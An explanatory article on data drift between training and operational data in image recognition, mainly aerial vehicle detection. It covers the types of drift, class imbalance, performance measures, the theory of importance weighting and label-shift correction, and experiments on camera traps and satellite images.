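# Data drift between training and operational data: how it degrades machine-learning performance, and the part played by class imbalance

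## What data drift and class imbalance are

Data drift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a model that finds vehicles in summer photographs of one region may miss many of them in winter photographs of another. The difference can exist from the first day of use or grow over months and years. Class imbalance is a large inequality in the number of training examples per class, such as a dataset with two hundred thousand cars and a few dozen helicopters. The two often occur together in image recognition and are easy to confuse because both concern how often things appear in data.

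### Learning from labelled images

An image classifier assigns an image, or a patch cut from one, to a class on a fixed list. An object detector also locates the objects it classifies. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021), which counts satellite pictures as aerial images, describes the task as localizing objects such as vehicles and ships on the Earth's surface and predicting their categories. Both kinds of model learn from examples that people have labelled. For a detector, a label is usually a box around each object and the name of its class.

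The model is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers. During training it produces an output for each labelled image, a loss function L measures how far that output lies from the label, and the training procedure changes the numbers a little so that the average loss falls. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write this average over n training examples as the empirical risk:

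R_emp(f) = (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The user of the model cares about the true risk, which is the expected loss over the images the model will process in use. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the true risk is the probability of an error. With enough examples, the empirical risk approaches the true risk, but only if the examples come from the same distribution as the images processed in use. Otherwise, a low training loss does not guarantee good performance in use.

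Developers do not rely on the training loss alone, since a model can memorise its examples, so they also test it on data held back from training. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper from the advocacy group Encode Justice, explain that developers usually split one dataset at random into a training part and a testing part. Both parts then have the same mixture of places, dates and cameras, so developers can detect memorisation from the test score but not dependence on those places, dates and cameras. *xView* (2018), a satellite dataset with 60 classes and about a million labelled objects, is broader than most, with images from various countries. Its creators divided it image by image, with about 60% of each class going to training on average and the rest to testing and validation. A good score on its test part is evidence of how well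 a model will handle similar images, but only weak evidence of how well it will handle images from another sensor or of a snow-covered town, unless the dataset contains enough of them.

### The types of data drift

Let X stand for an image and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of image and label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

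P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

The joint distribution of images and labels, P(X,Y), can be written as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). P(X) describes how often each sort of image occurs, and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for a given image. P(Y) gives the class frequencies, and P(X|Y) describes what members of a class look like. Data drift exists whenever P(X,Y) differs between training data and operational data, the data a model receives in use. The types of drift differ in which factor has changed.

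Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that "covariate" is the statistical term for an input, and gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the dataset-checking software DataEval, gives an example closer to aerial work, in which a vehicle detector is trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. Fog doesn't change whether a vehicle is a truck, but the detector has seen very few trucks in fog, so training gave it little opportunity to correct its errors on them.

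Under label shift, the class proportions P(Y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, a vehicle detector might be trained on aerial images of a suburb, where one vehicle in twenty is a truck, and then used over a freight terminal, where half are trucks but the trucks look the same as before. In medicine this is called prevalence shift, as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan.

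Label shift changes P(Y|X). Suppose 30% of trucks and 10% of cars appear as a blurred oblong. In the suburb, Bayes' rule gives the probability that such an oblong is a truck as 0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 14%. At the terminal, it is 75%. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly defines label shift as preserving P(Y|X) instead of P(X|Y).

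Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X): the same image now has a different correct label. In the pure case P(X) does not move at all. If a mapping agency decides that pickups, which its annotators have always labelled "car", will from now on count as trucks, every pickup the detector handles as before becomes an error. DataEval lists changed labelling standards among the causes, along with a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in another. (The formula printed beside that explanation has an equals sign between the old and new P(Y|X), where the text plainly requires "not equal".)

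A new class is a kind of object that occurs in operational data but has no label in the training data. For example, excavators may appear in images from a building site when the detector was trained to detect only cars, trucks and buses. The detector has no output for excavators, so it can only report a wrong class or report nothing. New classes deserve their own name, even though they could be treated as an extreme label shift from zero frequency to above zero, because the remedy for label shift fails. It rescales the model's existing estimates for each class, and the model has no estimate for excavators.

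Pure cases are probably the exception. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) argued that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer than the pure types, and considered them impossible to solve at the time. According to DataEval, however, real events often involve covariate shift, label shift and concept drift at once. The second view is more plausible for aerial images, because a new region seldom changes the background without also changing the traffic.

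### Names in the literature

The study of drift got its general vocabulary in 2009 from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, in which Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues collected work that began with a 2006 workshop. The book defined dataset shift as a difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Amos Storkey opens the first chapter with a camera company that wants to sell its pattern-recognition software for use on other cameras, and asks whether the company needs to worry. The term "covariate shift" is older, and Storkey traces it to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

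Three years later Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that authors were still choosing their own names for the same idea, among them "changing environments", "fracture points" and "contrast mining". They recommended "dataset shift" for the whole and "concept shift" for what most people called concept drift. The field did not follow them consistently:

- *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, with "virtual drift" for a change in P(X) and "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X).
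- *CaDrift* (2026) reserves "distributional shift" for a change in P(Y|X), though elsewhere the phrase covers everything.
- *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) notes that usage varies and keeps "dataset shift" for the case in which P(X) and P(Y|X) both change.
- Tamang and colleagues apply "concept shift" and "semantic shift" to the appearance of new classes.
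- Colijn and Podar treat "model drift" as the wider term and data drift as one part of it.

Some of these differences are substantive, as the fog example shows. DataEval classes fog as covariate shift. Storkey uses a separate term, domain shift, for changes in how a system measures the world, such as different lighting. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only in problems where the inputs cause the label. Under their definitions, fog is concept shift if one regards the truck as the cause of the pixels, because fog then changes P(X|Y), but covariate shift if one regards the label as something an annotator writes down after looking at the picture. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) argues that a definition based on any change in P(X,Y) does not reveal which part of the data-generating process has changed, and proposes classifying drift by causal mechanism.

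Below, "data drift" means any difference between training and operational data in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. "Concept drift" means only a change in the correct label for a given input. "Covariate shift" includes changes in the inputs caused by fog.

### Where drift comes from

People who operate a detector know that the aircraft has a new camera or that it is January, but they do not observe the data distributions. The practical causes of drift fall into three groups, which correspond only loosely to the types of drift.

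| Cause | Example for an aerial vehicle detector | Type of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: place, season, weather | Snow on roads that were bare in the training images | Covariate shift, often with label shift |
| Imagery: sensor, angle, resolution | Coarser pixels, or a slanting view in place of a vertical one | Covariate shift |
| Object classes: different frequency | Many more trucks than before | Label shift |
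| Object classes: altered objects or labels | Repainted trucks; pickups that now count as trucks | Covariate shift for the paint, concept drift for the pickups |
| Object classes: new objects | Excavators, absent from the training labels | New class |

A change in environment often alters several things at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of a remote-sensing classifier that is trained on one area in one season, then used in a different season and in a region with a different mix of terrain. The difference in terrain changes how often each land class occurs. Environmental drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. *CaDrift* distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, from gradual drift, in which old and new conditions alternate for a while, and incremental drift, in which conditions change slightly at every step. Drift is recurrent when old conditions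 return, as they do each winter.

In real collections, differences in place are hard to separate from differences in imagery. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) used the public dataset DOTA, photographs of Selwyn in New Zealand from December 2012, and tiles from Utah at 12.5 cm per pixel. About 6.3% of the training windows cut from DOTA contained a vehicle, against 1.3% for New Zealand and 0.7% for Utah, even though the study kept a single class, small vehicles, which ought to rule out label shift. The way the images were cut and sampled may explain part of that gap. Still, a detector moved from DOTA to Utah would process far more empty ground per vehicle.

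Drift can also come from how people collect training data. If a sensor fails more often in bad weather, or annotators discard images they cannot read, the training set under-represents those conditions. Statisticians call this sample selection bias, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues argue that it is a cause of drift rather than a type of drift. Because of it, drift can be present on the first day of operation, before any change in the world.

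### Class imbalance

Some classes of object appear far more often than others in aerial images. The part of xView that *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) used has 210,938 examples of Small Car, 55 of Helicopter and 17 of Railway Vehicle, or about 12,400 small cars for each railway vehicle. Part of this gap comes from inconsistent labels, since the passenger cars and tank cars of trains are labeled as separate classes. Drone images are also imbalanced, but less severely. In the dataset that *Towards Resolving the Challenge of Long-tail Distribution in UAV Images* (2020) examined, a few "head" classes make up more than 70% of all objects, while "tail" classes such as tricycles contain very few.

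Class imbalance is a property of one dataset, whereas data drift is a difference between two. If one vehicle in a thousand is a helicopter in both the training and operational data, the classes are severely imbalanced but there is no drift. Drift can also occur when the training set is perfectly balanced, for example if fog appears only in the operational data. Some papers conflate the two; *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists class imbalance among the results of label shift. A shift in class frequencies can make operational data more imbalanced, but a training set can be imbalanced without any shift.

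To give a rare class more weight, developers often discard examples of the common classes until the numbers match. Storkey, in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, points out that this creates a label shift by design, because the model will work on the unequal mixture. Since the shift is known, it can be corrected. Suppose trucks are 1% of vehicles and the developers train on equal numbers of trucks and cars. When the model gives a patch a 50% probability of being a truck, weighting the classes back to their true frequencies lowers that to 1%. Many practitioners skip this step. Storkey reads the omission as an implicit judgement that a missed truck is worse than a false alarm, by the same factor that the balancing introduced. That judgement may be sensible, but nobody has made it deliberately.

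### Measures of performance

How much harm drift or imbalance does depends on what one measures. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 vehicles, and a model sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Model's output: truck | Model's output: car |
|---|---|---|
| 50 true trucks | 30 | 20 |
| 950 true cars | 10 | 940 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, here 970 of 1,000, or 97%. Recall is the share of a class's true members that the model finds, which for trucks is 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of the model's detections of a class that are correct, which for trucks is 30 of 40, or 75%. Accuracy is a poor guide to rare classes because a model that answered "car" every time would reach 95% accuracy with a recall of zero for trucks. A detector's recall falls when it misses a vehicle, and its precision falls when it mistakes a garden shed for one. Precision also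 depends on how common the class is, so it can change even when the model treats each object exactly as before.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model can be poorly calibrated even when it still ranks answers well, and DataEval warns that a change in class frequencies is enough to disrupt calibration.

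All of these figures are estimates, which can be very rough for rare classes. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a roadside system whose 16,581 training images are 86% passenger cars and SUVs and 0.5% commercial trucks. The test footage has only ten trucks in the familiar setting and ten in the unfamiliar one. Getting one more or one fewer truck right therefore changes the measured recall by ten percentage points, and a real loss of that size between the two settings would be impossible to tell from chance.

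## What theory shows about drift and scarce classes

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, developers can in principle calculate a model's error in use from labelled training data. Let P_tr be the distribution of the training data and P_op that of the operational data. Since P(y|x) is the same in both, the true risk in use is

R_op(f) = Σ P_op(x) · P(y|x) · L(f(x), y)

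where the sum runs over all images x and labels y. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_tr(x) gives

R_op(f) = Σ P_tr(x) · P(y|x) · w(x) · L(f(x), y), with w(x) = P_op(x) / P_tr(x)

This is an average over the training distribution in which each image is weighted by w(x), its importance weight. The method is called importance weighting.

For example, suppose 5% of the training images show fog and half of the operational images do. A classifier misclassifies 30% of vehicles in fog and 4% in clear air. On held-out training data, its error is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 5.3%. Each foggy image has a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each clear image a weight of 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. With these weights, the error on the same held-out images is 17%, which equals the error in operation. Developers can also apply the weights to the training loss, so that mistakes in fog count for more.

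Whether weighting improves the trained model depends on how flexible the model is. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) proves that, for very large samples, the best weight is the ratio w(x) if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is correctly specified. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. This trade-off doesn't arise for a model that can follow the whole curve. Large neural networks are closer to the flexible case, which is probably one reason reweighting often changes them little.

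Weighting cannot make up for images missing from the training data. If no training image shows snow, P_tr(x) is zero for every snowy image and the ratio is undefined. The weighted average then describes only the part of the operation without snow. Having a few snowy images is not much better. If one of 10,000 training images shows snow, but half of the operational images do, that one image has a weight of 5,000. Half of the estimate then depends on whether the model gets that image right.

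### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allowed both the inputs and their labels to change, and asked how large the error in use can become. Their answer applies to a classifier h with two possible outputs, chosen from a set H of candidates such as all linear classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_op(h) ≤ ε_tr(h) + ½ · d + 4 · √[(2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

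- ε_op(h) and ε_tr(h) are the error rates of h on the operational and the training distribution.
- d measures how far apart the inputs are. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the training inputs and some share of the operational inputs. d is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair in H produces, measured on m unlabelled inputs from each side.
- The square root allows for chance in those samples. In it, v is the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of flexibility: the largest number of points that classifiers in H can split into two classes in every possible way.
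- λ is the lowest sum of training error and operational error that any single classifier in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On operational data, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than on training data, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the allowance for sampling.

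Changes in the inputs raise d, while conflicts between old and new labels raise λ. When the mapping agency starts to count pickups as trucks, for example, the images stay the same, so d is zero. But if pickups are 15% of vehicles, every classifier now has a combined error of at least 15%. The change raises only λ, which cannot be measured from unlabelled images.

This is also the main reason the bound rarely predicts an actual loss. Estimating λ requires labelled operational data, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough of it would not need to adapt an old model. Two further problems appear in their own test, in which linear classifiers sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative. With a VC dimension of 1,601 and 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, the square-root term alone is about 9.7 at δ = 0.05, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing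 it to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews per product type. They left this term out, treated λ as negligible, and replaced the distance d with an approximation that is easier to compute. For models trained on book or DVD reviews and tested on clothing reviews, the distance term was still well above one half, so the bound allowed an error rate worse than random guessing.

The third problem is that d depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, not on the model in use. If some classifier in H can perfectly separate winter images from summer images, d generally reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound no longer limits the error, even though a vehicle detector might lose only a few points of recall between the two seasons. The measure is more useful for comparisons. In the review test, the more distant product types gave higher error on clothing.

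In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that, in general, no learning method can escape these terms, even if it also uses the unlabelled operational data. In their simplest example, the data are evenly spaced points on a line. The training data contain every second point, all labelled 0, and the operational data contain the points in between, all labelled 1. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds. The two sets of points are spread almost identically, so d is tiny. Yet a classifier that has learned to answer 0 is wrong about nearly every operational point, and λ is close to 1. Giving the operational points a very small probability in the training data would not help, so importance weighting needs more than a ratio that is mathematically defined.

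The paper also examines weighting the labelled examples to resemble the unlabelled operational data as closely as possible. It describes pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data in which this weighting greatly lowers the error in one task and greatly raises it in the other. Real images differ from alternating points in that two very similar pictures usually have the same label, but this is an additional assumption that covariate shift does not include.

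### What label shift does to precision and accuracy

Under label shift, each class looks the same as before, so a model makes the same kinds of mistakes on it. The model's overall error is the average of its error rates on each class, weighted by how common the classes are. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a ResNet-50, a standard neural network for images, which had an average error of about 24% on the photograph collection ImageNet but as high as 80% on some classes. If those classes became common, the average would climb towards 80% even if the model and the objects stayed the same.

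Precision is even more sensitive to class frequencies, and accuracy can stay high when precision falls. Suppose a model that detects helicopters in images has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate (the share of images without a helicopter that it flags) of 0.05. The table gives its results on 10,000 images when half of them contain a helicopter and when 1% do.

| | Half contain a helicopter | 1% contain a helicopter |
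|---|---|---|
| Helicopter images found | 4,500 | 90 |
| Helicopter images missed | 500 | 10 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Other images correctly passed over | 4,750 | 9,405 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.154 |
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.950 |

Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both columns. Precision falls sharply because there are now 99 images without a helicopter for each image with one, and 5% of those 99 produce an alarm. An analyst has to check between six and seven alarms to find one helicopter. Accuracy rises because the model is right more often on images without helicopters than on images with them, and nearly all the images are now without. A team that tested on a balanced set and then monitored only accuracy would see an improvement and miss the fall in precision.

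The best threshold for raising an alarm also shifts when class proportions change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with two classes that have bell-shaped distributions. In training, the classes are equally common and the best boundary lies halfway between them. When one class grows to 80% of the data, the best boundary moves towards the other class, and a model that keeps the old boundary makes avoidable errors.

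### Correcting for new class frequencies

If the new class frequencies are known, the correction is simple. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y) · P(y), and under label shift only the second factor has changed. So one multiplies the model's probability for each class by the ratio of new to old frequency, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P_op(y|x) = r(y) · P_tr(y|x) / Σ r(k) · P_tr(k|x), with r(y) = P_op(y) / P_tr(y)

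where the sum runs over all classes k. Suppose the helicopter model learned from balanced data and gives an image a probability of 0.80. In use, 1% of images contain a helicopter, so the ratio is 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 for "helicopter" and 0.99/0.50 = 1.98 for "no helicopter". The products are 0.016 and 0.396, and the corrected probability is 0.016/0.412, or 0.039. The model now has to give a score of 0.99 before a helicopter is as likely as not.

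With two classes, this correction never changes which of two images has the higher score. It acts as a stricter threshold, which removes false alarms but misses more helicopters. The model cannot regain its original combination of high recall and high precision unless it gets better at distinguishing the classes.

The correction also relies on four assumptions. Examples of each class must look the same as before, and the training data must contain every class that occurs in use. The model's probabilities must be well calibrated on data like its training data. If the model is right in only 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.80, the corrected figure should be 0.023 instead of 0.039. Someone must also know the new class frequencies.

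Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate them from the model's outputs on unlabelled data. For the helicopter model, let π be the unknown share of images with a helicopter and a the share on which the model raises an alarm. Then

a = 0.90 · π + 0.05 · (1 − π), and therefore π = (a − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

If the model raises an alarm on 5.85% of images, the estimate is that 1% of the images contain helicopters. With more than two classes, a confusion matrix replaces the recall and false-positive rate. It records how often the model gives each output for each true class, and solving a system of linear equations gives the estimate. Epidemiologists anticipated this estimator in 1966, and Saerens and colleagues returned to it in 2002.

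Lipton and colleagues' motivating case is a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. They suspect that the true rate is higher still, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to classify uncertain cases as negative. If its recall is 50% and half of its original alarms were false, the same calculation gives a true rate of 9.9%. The share of alarms can therefore overstate the frequency of a class, as with the helicopters, or understate it, as here.

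The method is weak where classes are rare. It divides by the difference between recall and false-positive rate, which magnifies any error in the share of alarms. If these rates were 0.15 and 0.05, the error would grow tenfold. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out the same danger for small errors in the confusion matrix. The estimate also varies by chance. With 1,000 operational images and a true helicopter rate of 1%, its standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the estimated ratios that contains the factor 1/σ², where σ is small when the model confuses classes. Even for a perfect model, σ equals the training frequency of the rarest class, so the factor is 100 times as large if that class makes up 1% of the training data instead of 10%.

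A violated assumption can do as much harm. If haze raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 6% while the share of helicopters stays at 1%, the formula puts their share at 2.2%, and the correction makes the model too ready to report them. Other estimators use the same information differently. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares the confusion-matrix method with maximum likelihood, which looks for the class frequencies that best explain the model's outputs. It cites earlier work in which maximum likelihood did worse when applied naively. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) still starts from the same linear equations and assumes that each class keeps its appearance.

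### How a small number of examples limits a classifier

Correcting for class frequencies does not establish how well a model can learn a rare class. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) proved in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* that in one setting no method can do much better than undersampling, even though it discards examples of the common classes to balance the data.

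In their setting each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and there are two classes. The training data contain n_maj examples of the common class and n_min of the rare one, while the model has to work on an equal mixture. Each class has a smooth density, which cannot change between two points by more than the distance between them. Beyond that, nothing is known about its shape. The authors measure excess error, the amount by which a model's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. For any learning method, there are distributions on which the expected excess error is at least

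(1/600) · 1 / n_min^(1/3)

The number of examples from the common class does not appear. To classify an input, a model has to compare how likely each class is to produce it. With unlimited examples of cars, we would know exactly how often cars produce each input, but the comparison would still depend on an uncertain estimate for helicopters.

Undersampling improves at the same rate. The version analysed is very simple. It discards the surplus common examples, divides the line into about n_min^(1/3) intervals, and labels each interval by a vote among its remaining examples. Its expected excess error is at most a constant divided by n_min^(1/3). In both formulas, halving the error takes eight times as many rare examples.

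The result shows how error falls as data grow, not how large the error is for any particular class. For the 17 railway vehicles in the xView data, the lower limit would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result is also a worst case over all smooth densities, and images have more structure than smoothness alone. A network that has learned edges, shadows and wheels from cars can reuse them for trucks.

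In a small experiment, Chatterji and colleagues found the pattern they had predicted. They started with 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, kept a fifth for validation, and tested on equal numbers of each. Adding only dog photographs raised the accuracy of neural networks by about six percentage points. Adding only cat photographs brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Their comparison of published results is less favourable to undersampling, and shows that discarding data can lower accuracy when another method can use them. Undersampling came within about four points of the best method on four of six datasets, but on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reached 53.1% accuracy against the best method's 59.5%.

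Theory also includes cases where the common class's surplus examples help. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift*, studied a linear classifier for two bell-shaped classes with different centres but the same spread. When each example had five times as many measurements as there were rare examples, training on moderately imbalanced data gave a lower error than cutting the common class to the size of the rare one. At a ratio of 2.5, cutting gave the lower error under moderate imbalance, but once the common class was eight to ten times as large as the rare one, discarding data raised the error at both ratios. This doesn't contradict the limit of Chatterji and colleagues, because the two classes share a spread and so examples of one carry information about the other. The advantage of keeping the surplus shrinks with strong regularisation,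 a penalty that keeps the classifier simple. It disappears under extreme imbalance, where the classifier assigns everything to the common class because its threshold is still set for the training frequencies.

Scarcity can also affect a condition instead of a class, as when a training set has 10,000 images in clear air and only 100 in fog. If the correct label for a given input is the same in both groups, clear images can help with foggy ones, but only where the two groups contain similar inputs. Chatterji and colleagues define their overlap τ as one minus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups assign to any set of inputs. It is 0 when the groups have no inputs in common and 1 when they are identical. The lower limit on excess error becomes

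(1/200) · 1 / N^(1/3), with N = (2 − τ) · n_min + τ · n_maj

With no overlap, N is 200 and the clear images contribute nothing. N rises to about 300 with an overlap of 0.01 and to 1,190 with an overlap of 0.1, and the latter lowers the limit by about 45%. The common group begins to matter when the overlap approaches n_min/n_maj, which is 0.01 here. A lower limit means only that improvement is possible, and a method that discards the clear images cannot achieve that improvement.

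The paper describes this much overlap as unrealistic. That is probably right for whole images, because the overlap can be no larger than the sum of the two error rates of a classifier that tells fog from clear air, and telling them apart is easy. However, the required overlap shrinks as the imbalance grows, and the outlines of vehicles may overlap much more than whole images do. Under label shift, overlap between classes does not help in this way, because classes that produce the same inputs are harder to tell apart.

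### Why unlabelled data do not reveal accuracy

Importance weighting gives a classifier's error on operational data under covariate shift, and a similar calculation with class frequencies gives it under label shift. Both require knowing which type of drift has occurred. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this requirement is unavoidable. Even someone who fully knows the training distribution and the distribution of operational inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if their assumptions leave a single possible P_op(y|x). Determining the accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best classifier for the new data.

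The suburb with 5% trucks provides a simple example. There, 30% of trucks and 10% of cars appear as a blurred oblong, so 11% of all vehicles do. The probability that an oblong is a truck is about 14%, and for the clearer vehicles it is about 4%. A model with no further information therefore answers "car" every time and is right in 95% of cases. Now suppose that 20% of the vehicles in the operational images are oblongs. There are at least two explanations:

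- Half of the vehicles are now trucks, and each class looks as it did before. This is label shift, and the model's accuracy is 50%.
- Blurred vehicles have become more common, but an oblong is as likely to be a truck as before. This is covariate shift, and the accuracy is 94%.

The input distribution and the model's outputs are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the images or the model's confidence can distinguish 50% from 94%. Garg and colleagues give a continuous version with two overlapping bell curves, in which a method that is correct under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

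Accuracy estimates can still be useful, because a method can work well on the kinds of drift that actually occur. The same paper proposes a method based on the model's confidence, which was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on the paper's benchmarks. The paper states that this method too must fail under some shifts. Choosing between the two explanations for the blurred vehicles requires information from outside the unlabelled images, such as a weather record, a count of trucks at the gate, or correct labels for a sample of the oblongs.

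## Experiments that change the environment, the imagery or the object classes

Researchers cannot tell from unlabelled operational data how much accuracy a model has lost, but they can measure the loss if they have labels for both the old and the new conditions. They train a model under the old conditions, leave it unchanged, and compare its scores under both. The measured loss depends partly on which score they use as the baseline.

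### New places and later years

Biologists fix camera traps in one place in the wild, where the cameras take pictures when they sense heat or motion. The background at each site barely changes, so researchers can test a model on the same kinds of animal against familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) did this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, using 20 sites in the American Southwest and 15 classes of animal. They trained a classifier on 13,553 images from ten sites, then tested it on 15,827 other images from those sites and 23,275 images from nine new ones. At the familiar sites, they split training and test images by alternate days, because a single cut-off date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife.

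They also trained detectors to locate the animals. The table gives the detector results as mean average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and is 100% for a perfect detector.

| Model and measure | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on whole images, error | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Classifier on cropped animals, error | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Detector on single images, mean average precision | 77.1% | 70.2% |
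| Detector on short bursts of images, mean average precision | 84.8% | 84.1% |

The classifier's error more than doubled at new sites. The detector lost about seven points on single images, but less than one point when it could use its most confident detection from a burst. Detecting an animal in a new place seems easier than identifying its species. The detectors were still far from reliable, with a precision of only 1% at 95% recall.

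Adding more images from the same sites improved accuracy at new sites only slightly. In supplementary runs with cropped images of animals, accuracy was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images per site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all. Beery and colleagues also estimated that a class needs 10,000 training examples to reach the same error at new sites that it reaches with 500 at familiar ones. This estimate is rough because the trend lines behind it fit the data poorly, with an average r² of 0.26.

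### Reliance on background

A classifier can lower its training loss by using anything in the image that correlates with the label, including the background. In an example from Beery and colleagues, a commercial image-recognition service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but for a cow on a beach it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" and no animal. A few pictures are little evidence of how often this happens, but *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites several experiments in which object classifiers relied on the background instead of the object.

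Relying on the background often gives correct predictions on the training data. Suppose bobcats are nine times as common as coyotes at one camera site, and a certain blurred shape is twice as likely to come from a coyote as from a bobcat. At this site, the odds that such a shape is a bobcat are 9 × ½, or 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. A model that recognises the site by its rocks is therefore right to predict "bobcat". At a new site with similar rocks but equal numbers of both animals, the model still predicts "bobcat", although the same shape now has a 67% probability of being a coyote.

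In this example, the probability of each label for a given image has changed, so the shift is not purely covariate shift, and importance weighting alone would not correct the error. The problem can also arise when overall class frequencies stay the same. In the camera-trap experiment, the two groups of sites had a similar mix of species overall, although the mix varied from site to site.

Cropping the images removed most of the background and reduced the performance gap between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11. This is consistent with the classifier relying on the background but doesn't prove it, because cropping also makes the animal larger and removes the need to locate it. The remaining gap must have other causes, such as lighting, camera angle and any background left in the crop.

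### Larger tests across place and time

Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten training sites. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with natural drift, includes iWildCam, a larger version of the task with 182 species and more than 200 training cameras. Koh and colleagues measured performance by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The F1 score of a class combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

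Macro F1 was 47.0 on new dates at the training cameras and 31.0 at new cameras. Accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. One would expect this if performance fell most on rare species, because common species and empty frames dominate accuracy. On a different group of new cameras, which the researchers used for tuning, macro F1 was higher (37.4) but accuracy was lower (62.7%). Koh and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the share of empty frames and the species present at each camera. Results at one group of new sites therefore only roughly predict results at another.

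For satellite images, WILDS uses the Functional Map of the World dataset, in which a model assigns each image to one of 62 types of building or land use. Koh and colleagues trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards, at locations absent from the training data. The table gives accuracy by region.

| Region | Images from before 2013 | Images from 2016 onwards |
|---|---|---|
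| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| All regions | 59.7% | 53.0% |

The overall loss was about seven points, but the loss in Africa was 37 points. Africa has few training images, but so does Oceania, which lost only 11 points, so an uneven training set cannot fully explain the loss in Africa.

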